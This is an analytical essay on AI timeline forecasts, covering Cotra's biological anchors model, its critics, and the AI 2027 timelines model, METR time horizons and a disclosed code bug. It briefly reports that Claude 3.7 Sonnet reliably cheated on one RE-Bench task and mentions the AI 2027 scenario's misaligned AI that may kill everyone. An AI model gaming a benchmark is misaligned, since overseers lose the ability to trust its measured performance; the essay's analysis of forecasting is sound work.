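Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra gave the required computation a wide distribution but used point estimates for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. The forecast is sensitive to the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The largest models of 2020 fell short of the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of roughly 10¹². Closing that gap takes 40 years if effective compute doubles every year, but only 13 if it grows eightfold each year. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to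 improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put other numbers into the model, using predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. With the superforecasters' median predictions for hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and Cotra's values for everything else, the model gave only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of the superforecasters' predictions had proved wrong by July 2023, even though they were made later than Cotra's and for an earlier date. Overall, the superforecasters expected transformative AI even later than these results imply.

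Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, recalls that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, changed each parameter to a value he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he did not admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found cause and effect hard to separate. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition was still central to his own forecasts.

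The model let Cotra, Kokotajlo and the superforecasters see which inputs they disagreed about, although it does not fix a date by itself. Some of those inputs could be measured within a few years. People who multiplied probabilities for Carlsmith's premises could expect few comparable measurements.

### Growth of 3.6 times a year, or 10.7

In 2023 Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to allow for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 (Alexander's later figure; Cotra gave 2052) to 2043. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI of what had happened since 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch estimated 10.7-fold growth. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's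 model, the median became 2030.

A constant growth rate reproduces most of this shift. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. At 3.6-fold growth a year, each doubling takes about six and a half months, so an increase that began in 2020 would finish around 2042. At 10.7-fold, each doubling takes about three and a half months, and the increase would finish around 2032.

Epoch's growth rate of 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold growth in the computation used for training and threefold growth from algorithms. Alexander's account also uses the figure 3.6 for a different quantity. Cotra and Davidson put growth from algorithms at about 1.3-fold, or 30% a year, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in the computation itself. The table corrects these assumptions one at a time.

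| Assumptions | Algorithms | Computation | Effective compute | Years for 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only computation corrected | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Epoch | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the assumptions about algorithms removes nine of the ten years. Cotra and Davidson were close on hardware prices and on companies' willingness to spend, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller error in the same direction as the one about algorithms.

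The mistake about algorithms began with Cotra's main source, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on a transformative model would be slower because researchers could not directly measure or optimise for it, as they could with a benchmark, and might have to solve several separate problems. She therefore lengthened the halving time, but noted that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

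Her adjustment explains less than half of the error. A 16-month halving time means 1.7-fold progress a year, still far below Epoch's threefold. Without the adjustment, the simplified calculation would have given 18 years instead of 22. The larger problem was the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, because researchers have already found most of the improvements on easy ones. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, while frontier AI still had a lot of room for improvement.

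Alexander concludes that correcting this one parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. That is true of the simplified calculation, where growth never slows, but her actual model included the ceilings. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach the 1,000-fold limit she set for the medium-horizon hypothesis in a little over six years. The requirement would reach its minimum around 2026 instead of 2040, but the developer in the earlier example would still have to wait until 2045 for cheaper hardware. Moving that date much earlier would require raising the ceiling as well as the rate.

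### Alexander's verdict and the reply

Alexander's verdict is mostly favourable. He credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from more computation and would be smooth enough to measure, when many people doubted both. But he says her date now looks about 20 years too late. As he describes the debate in early 2026, most estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and people who expect later dates mostly think current methods will fail. Her model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date he considers the current median. This is also a problem for Karnofsky's defence, because a model meant to set limits should not place its early limit so close to a later central estimate.

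He argues that the odd anchors did little harm, since the high and low ones cancel and the plausible one lies in the middle. Given the weights, this is right about the median. He adds that the choice of horizon makes little difference on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, but this is true only of small changes. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that gap takes about 13 years to close, which is more than the correction to the growth rate changes the forecast.

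Alexander also thinks that experience has ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis. He reasons that AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and that their METR time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks they can complete, was approaching a day. He confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the feedback it needs in training. Cotra had suggested that a model trained mainly to predict what comes next might apply its skills to much longer tasks. If so, success on tasks lasting hours is evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis, and her estimate of the required computation may have been too high.

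A critic who answered Alexander a few weeks later saw the cancelling anchors as a sign of a flawed method. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. The critic argued that because Cotra was willing to keep such an estimate, readers should distrust the others too. Averaging helps when several noisy methods measure the same thing, or when a list of alternatives includes the right one, but not when the process that produced the list has no connection to the truth. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman had already objected mainly to the report's "ecumenical" approach when he reviewed the draft in April 2020.

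Critics can fairly object to the use of nematodes, but the anchor that relies on them has a weight of only 10%, and Cotra herself was sceptical of it. The medium-horizon hypothesis does not have that flaw, because it uses a brain-sized network and measured scaling laws. Its weakest part is the horizon, which she supported with arguments but almost no data.

The critic and Alexander also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new approach to AI has arrived. Since about 2024, developers have improved their systems by using more computation for each answer, in addition to more training. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. The critic thinks it is just what Yudkowsky meant, and points out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. One commenter objected that long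 answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so the technique sped up progress without changing its long-run dependence on training. If the critic is right, a forecaster who corrected Cotra's growth rates would get an earlier date partly for the wrong reason.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a simpler argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s because either current methods would work quickly or somebody would find better ones in the meantime. The critic goes further and says that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. Current estimates support the critic on the direction of Cotra's error. But Yudkowsky's accuracy is harder to judge because he offered few numbers, the clearest being an even-odds bet on 2030 that he did not make entirely seriously.

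Another commenter suspected that the institution had shaped the result, and wrote that any bureaucracy can find a sincere employee to produce a 169-page report whose conclusion will not shock it. The report's cautious choices fit that suspicion, but they fit equally well with an author who wanted to avoid overstating her case. The suspicion is harder to reconcile with Cotra moving her median ten years earlier within two years of publication. The date also depended heavily on the model's inputs and changed when people corrected them, so the model as a whole was not rhetorical support. The extra anchors come closest to it, because they made the median look like the joint result of six estimates when one of them would have given nearly the same year.

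Nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, so anyone who says Cotra's date was too late is comparing it with other forecasts. Her estimates of the required computation can be tested sooner. If effective compute started at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7-fold a year, it passed the lifetime median in about 2025 and will pass the short-horizon median in about 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2035. The world economy is growing nowhere near 30% a year, which counts somewhat against the lifetime hypothesis, though new technology takes time to affect growth. If compute keeps growing at this rate and the economy is still growing at 3% a year in the late 2030s, the anchors will have been too low, and Cotra's mid-century date may look better than it does now.

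## How the AI 2027 timelines model computed its dates

Cotra used computation to measure how far away transformative AI was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who got a median of about 2030 from her spreadsheet, later led a team that instead used the length of the programming tasks AI systems could complete.

In April 2025 his team, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In March 2027, the story's leading AI company develops a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding in AI research. This speeds up the company's research so much that superintelligent AI arrives the same year and automates the economy within another year or two. Whether AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do. One of the story's five research supplements contains a simulation of when a superhuman coder will arrive.

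*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The AI does not have to be able to decide which experiments are worth running. Eli Lifland belonged to the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR, the organisation whose data they used. They built two models, "time horizon extension" and "benchmarks and gaps", and asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for their own estimates.

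### The METR time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hired skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long the successful ones took. It then had each AI system attempt the same tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

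chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), is always shorter. It is a fifth of h if β is 0.86 and a tenth if β is 0.6. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

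A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

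The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code would have been faster. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore had to guess how a horizon on METR's tasks would translate into ordinary work at an AI company.

### Extending the trend

A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate is a straight line on METR's chart, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls "a great place for a forecast to start". The time horizon extension model estimates how long the 80% horizon will take to grow from 15 minutes, the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, to the length a superhuman coder needs. The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

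| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of constant doubling times | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
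| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The required horizons are measured in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, and differ by a factor of about 80. Lifland thought an AI able to handle six-month tasks from real jobs could probably automate large coding projects. He raised the requirement to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs and the people METR timed were not the best engineers. On problems in METR's own code, for instance, outsiders had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. Jurkovic considered ten years a sensible upper limit and expected an AI with a horizon of only one month to automate much of AI research.

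The doubling time of 4.5 months is a compromise. METR's data gave seven months for the whole period since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, though the second estimate relied on few data points. Another programming benchmark gave 2.5 months.

From 15 minutes, it takes about ten doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about 16.3 to reach Lifland's.

| Growth | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold |
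|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 72 | 168 |

The simulation then shortens all these times, because AI should speed up AI research well before it can do all the coding. In Lifland's median case, AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrives. In the model, half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the half from algorithms.

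The speed-up cuts the time roughly in half. Using the median of every range and including the four extra months, Lifland's model takes 77 months without the speed-up and about 40 with it if the doubling time is constant. With the 10% acceleration, it takes 41 months without the speed-up and about 21 with it. In the full Monte Carlo simulation, Lifland's median was August 2027, 29 months after March 2025. His most likely year was 2026, and his 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

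### Why the accelerating curve ends after 45 months

With the 10% rule, the first n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, the total approaches 45 months. The horizon after t months is

starting horizon × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

where 6.6 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. Counting from March 2025, that happens in December 2028, even if AI never speeds up AI research. The limit is the same whatever the starting horizon or the threshold.

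A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take more than 13 years, but on the accelerating curve they add only eight months to the time to reach Lifland's threshold. The median moved much further than the most likely date because more than half of the runs do not use the accelerating curve.

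In an appendix to the supplement, Lifland objects that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also lower the chance of acceleration, since the arguments for it are weaker at short horizons. This is fair, since nobody would give a 15-nanosecond system a 45% chance of accelerating growth. But acceleration also makes the forecast insensitive to realistic changes. Raising the threshold from 1.5 months to ten years, the largest disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic, adds 28 months if the doubling time stays constant and only eight if growth accelerates.

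Their main argument for acceleration was that people seem to need less extra skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day ones. About 4.3 doublings separate a one-day task from a one-month task, so the 10% rule implies that AI will take about 37% less time to make the later step than the earlier one. A pseudonymous computational physicist who published a long critique of the model in June 2025 doubted that this pattern holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects.

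Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster growth since 2024. However, METR had compared several curves with its data up to March 2025 and found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. This is evidence against past acceleration, but it cannot rule out acceleration that starts at longer horizons.

### Benchmarks and gaps

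The time horizon extension model uses its threshold to account for everything that makes real work harder than METR's tasks. The benchmarks and gaps model, which Lifland trusted more, estimates those difficulties separately. It begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one that an AI could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

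The model starts from the date when an AI averages 1.5 on these tasks, roughly what the best human could achieve with eight hours on each. The leading score in early 2025 was about 0.6. The simulation then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate in months, assuming the pace of progress in 2024.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
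|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

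Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the first gap from a required horizon and a doubling time, and the cost gap from data on falling AI prices. They relied mostly on judgement for the others. For the gap about vague instructions, Lifland guessed that losing automatic feedback would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would have solved much of the problem. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the three ranges and used the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed "roughly right".

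Jurkovic tried to measure the same gap. He found that AI performance on tasks METR had rated "messier" lagged 7 to 15 months behind that on tidier ones. He then reduced his estimate of the gap, partly because he expected an AI that could complete very long projects to have crossed about half of it already.

The simulation gave a median of December 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but it allowed three times as long as he did for AI to learn to handle vague instructions, and almost four times as long for large codebases. Its forecasters pointed out that an AI inside a company must deal with dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing, and that fixing a bug may require understanding a million lines of code.

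In forecasts that also allowed for events outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch added about a year because governments might intervene and leading companies might suffer setbacks or not prioritize superhuman coders.

### What the physicist found in the code

One complaint in the June 2025 critique was that Lifland and Jurkovic gave most parameters a range but fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the acceleration at 10%. On the accelerating curve, doubling the starting horizon to 30 minutes brings the date forward by only about a month. The rate of acceleration matters much more. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's threshold, leaving out the speed-up from AI research.

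| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to Lifland's threshold | Limit for any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 22 | 22.5 |

The physicist also pointed out that growth in the "exponential" case is faster than exponential, because the model applies the speed-up from AI research to every run, even when the nominal doubling time is constant. Removing the speed-up from the benchmarks and gaps model moved Lifland's median about four years later but hardly changed the most likely date. Much of what a reader might attribute to METR's trend therefore came from an assumption about how much AI will help researchers.

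To test that assumption, the physicist ran the speed-up equation backwards. With Jurkovic's values, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. In the supplement, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The equation's starting multiplier of 1.1 looks consistent with that estimate, but its multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6 when it should have been close to 1.

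The supplement forecasts RE-Bench scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which reaches 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation never uses this curve. The simulation draws the date from ranges that the forecasters chose, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The curve also depends on a guess, because Lifland and Jurkovic set its ceiling at about 2.0. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off near the current score and never reached 1.5. The original text, which survives in the forum post *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, claimed that changing the ceiling "doesn't change the forecast much". Lifland and Jurkovic had only tried changes of about 0.25, and in December 2025 they added the words "within this range".

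The physicist at first called the RE-Bench section a falsehood, claiming that the write-up left out the ranges the simulation actually used. Those ranges appear in a table in the same section. The physicist corrected the critique and apologised, but still thought most readers would assume the fitted curve was an input to the simulation.

The physicist's most general objection was that METR's data could not determine the shape of the growth curve. To show this, the physicist fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points then available. The first was the supplement's accelerating curve, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of about 4.6 months and an acceleration of 8.4%. The second was a curve whose growth rate rises steadily. The two fit the past data almost equally well, and both fit better than the curves in the simulation. The first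 reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second reaches a few months.

### What Lifland conceded and what he defended

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded the physicist $500 under the project's scheme for rewarding corrections, but said the critique did not overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

They withdrew their argument that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it was evidence of acceleration, after the physicist showed that it was, if anything, evidence against it. They agreed to make clear that the exponential case also accelerates and that the RE-Bench dates came from judgement. They thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model at all, and explained that it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizon data. They also apologised for publicly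 sharing a chart that did not match the model. Lifland called the choice of accelerating curve "fairly arbitrary", although he found it more plausible than the physicist's alternative.

Lifland had the better argument about the RE-Bench ceiling. He saw no sense in a fit that levelled off at 0.5 when METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0. He also defended using judgement where data are missing, since a model that left out every unmeasured factor would leave out some of the most important ones. He still thought growth had about an even chance of accelerating even without help from AI research. He said that if it did not, the rest of the model would still give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

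By then Lifland had revised both models. He dated the update 7 May 2025, and it appeared on the website in June, after the physicist had written most of the critique. He credited another reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring the changes.

| Lifland's forecast | April 2025 median | Modal year | May 2025 median | Modal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 | 2026 | February 2029 | 2027 |
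| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | March 2030 | 2027 or 2028 |

The updated models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. Most of the delay came from a more realistic treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time horizon model and eight months to the benchmarks and gaps model. Lifland also replaced the single value for the rate of acceleration with a range. This added only one month to each model, because a range around the old value barely moves the median, even though the rate strongly affects the date in any single run.

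Lifland also changed when the acceleration begins. Growth now had only a 25% chance of accelerating from the start, and a further 65% chance of starting to accelerate at some longer horizon. The physicist saw no justification for this, because recent data could no longer support an acceleration that had not begun. Lifland answered that the argument about skills is strongest for very long tasks. For example, going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier to him than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. His answer is coherent, but a delayed start makes the acceleration harder to test, because a period of steady growth is no longer strong evidence against it.

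Lifland had not had time to study the critique of the speed-up equation closely, and he replied that the speed-up seemed reasonable intuitively. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic disclosed that the code for this equation had a bug. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1:

intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^s

as coded: 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

Here, s is the share of progress already made. Both formulas give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, but halfway through, the intended formula gives 1.87 and the coded one gives 3.06. The bug moved the median forecast date about nine months earlier.

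The coding error also explains the failed backcast. Before the start date, s is negative, so the coded multiplier falls towards zero, while the intended one falls only to 1. The intended formula therefore implies that AI had made algorithmic progress about 10% faster since 2022, well within Jurkovic's range. The physicist had blamed the equation rather than a coding error, but the backcast had revealed a real fault six months before Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed it.

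### The curves against METR's measurements of 2026

The model's curves describe 80% horizons, while most headlines about METR's results give the much longer 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is most likely a 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons in 2025, and about a tenth as long for Opus 4.6, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly four to eight hours.

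The table compares these figures with curves that start from 15 minutes in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rows with a speed-up use Lifland's median values and the original code, including the bug.

| Curve | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7.5 months | 45 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1.6 hours | 4.7 hours |
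| Doubling every 4.5 months, with speed-up | 2.1 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 10% acceleration | 1.9 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 10% acceleration, with speed-up | 4.2 hours | About 700 hours |
| METR's measurements | 1.2 hours | Perhaps 4 to 8 hours |

The accelerating curve with the speed-up has clearly failed at these median values. It predicted an 80% horizon of more than four working months by September 2026, about a hundred times the likely figure. METR's long-run trend was too slow. The other three curves were too high in February but roughly right by September, if the conversion from 50% to 80% horizons is sound.

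METR's methods changed between these measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new tasks and a change of testing software raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the AI 2027 curves begin, rose only from 56 to 60 minutes.

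In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, especially for older models. The 15-minute starting value comes from the old method, so it is probably somewhat too low, and growth since then was probably a little slower than the table suggests.

Other analysis choices change the measured horizon even more. METR fitted the results for Opus 4.6 in several reasonable ways and found that the 80% horizon could be up to twice as long. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. The published confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

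A rival explanation is that growth got faster once and will slow down again. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. In January METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and Faisal gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for November. The accelerating curve requires the doubling time to shrink, and these estimates do not show this, but METR changed its tasks again between them. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

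Some of the 2026 evidence concerns the threshold rather than the curve. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data on real work inside the company and found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implies. Both findings favour Lifland's ten-year threshold over Jurkovic's 1.5 months, because Lifland set his high to allow for work messier than METR's tasks.

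The data do not yet show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. The time horizon grows from 15 to 70 minutes in a year if it doubles every 5.4 months, but also if the first doubling takes 5.75 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. By September 2026, constant doubling gives 2.9 hours and acceleration gives 3.5, a much smaller difference than METR's choice of fitting method can make. The two curves will not differ by a factor of two until about May 2027. Without any speed-up from AI research, the accelerating curve reaches Lifland's threshold in January 2029 and the constant-doubling curve reaches it in June 2032.

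## From the AI 2027 model to its title, its chart and the press

The simulations behind *AI 2027* forecast a single milestone, the superhuman coder, and gave a wide range of dates for it. Most people know the forecast by the year in its title, and many took that as the year the authors expected AI to overtake humanity. When the scenario came out in April 2025, none of its five authors had a median estimate of 2027.

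### Four kinds of date

The events in the AI 2027 scenario happen in the year that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered most likely (his modal year). The simulations produced medians, and the authors also had "all-things-considered" medians, which allow for factors the model leaves out.

| Quantity in April 2025 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario's year | Superhuman coder, then an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
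| Kokotajlo's modal year | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Medians of Lifland's two simulations | Superhuman coder | August 2027 and December 2028 |
| Lifland's all-things-considered median | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland's all-things-considered median | AGI | 2031 |

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, Eli Lifland explains how he got from the simulations to his own dates. He set his median for a superhuman coder later than the median from either simulation, because the model might be flawed or incomplete and because other methods gave later dates. He then added a year to get from a superhuman coder to AGI, which the team defines as AI that is better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task.

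The mode can come before the median because many individually unlikely events can cause a delay. One reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a round-up from the first weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project replied that such shocks were part of why its median was later than its mode. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, a story made of likely events would leave out all three, but the chance that at least one happens is 66%. A story in which the most likely thing always happens next will therefore tend to reach its outcome before its author's median date.

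Kokotajlo recalls that the authors disclosed in the scenario's first footnote that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story to make it more engaging, announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The front page of the scenario's website called it the team's "best guess", so a reader could reasonably infer a much higher probability for 2027 from that page than from Alexander's post.

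The team also wrote two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which humans keep control of it. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, that they did this partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were. But both endings branch from the same events in 2027, so the second ending conveys uncertainty about the outcome, not the date.

### The order of beliefs, story and model

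Readers can use the team's January 2026 history to check whether the date or the model came first. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, although the 2018 figure is reconstructed from a probability he had entered on a forecasting site. The table gives the later figures.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
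| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No new figure | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Work begins on the first draft |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model |
| February 2025 | 2028 | No new figure | |
| March 2025 | No new figure | No new figure | METR publishes its time horizon data |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Publication |

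Kokotajlo had therefore settled on 2027 about a year before anyone began drafting the scenario, and more than two years before METR published the trend that the time horizon extension model extrapolates. The team added that model late, as a simpler complement to the benchmarks and gaps model.

His original reasons were more informal and required no simulation. As Lifland recalls them, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already good at most things except long projects that require planning and correcting mistakes. He thought developers had done little training aimed at that weakness, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark on which AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued.

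Lifland told AXRP that the supplements influenced the story to different degrees. The team finished much of the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the scenario. It listed several possible goals for a misaligned AI, then gave the story's AI the goals it thought most likely. The forecast of how quickly AI would improve after automating coding helped space out the later milestones. But moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the timelines forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

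### Tuned to intuition, or a check on it

Lifland listed his reasons for publishing the model despite its flaws in a reply to the computational physicist who had criticized it in June 2025. One was that "we wanted to justify the timelines in AI 2027, given limited time". Taken with the chronology, this sounds like an admission that the team built the model to support a date it already had.

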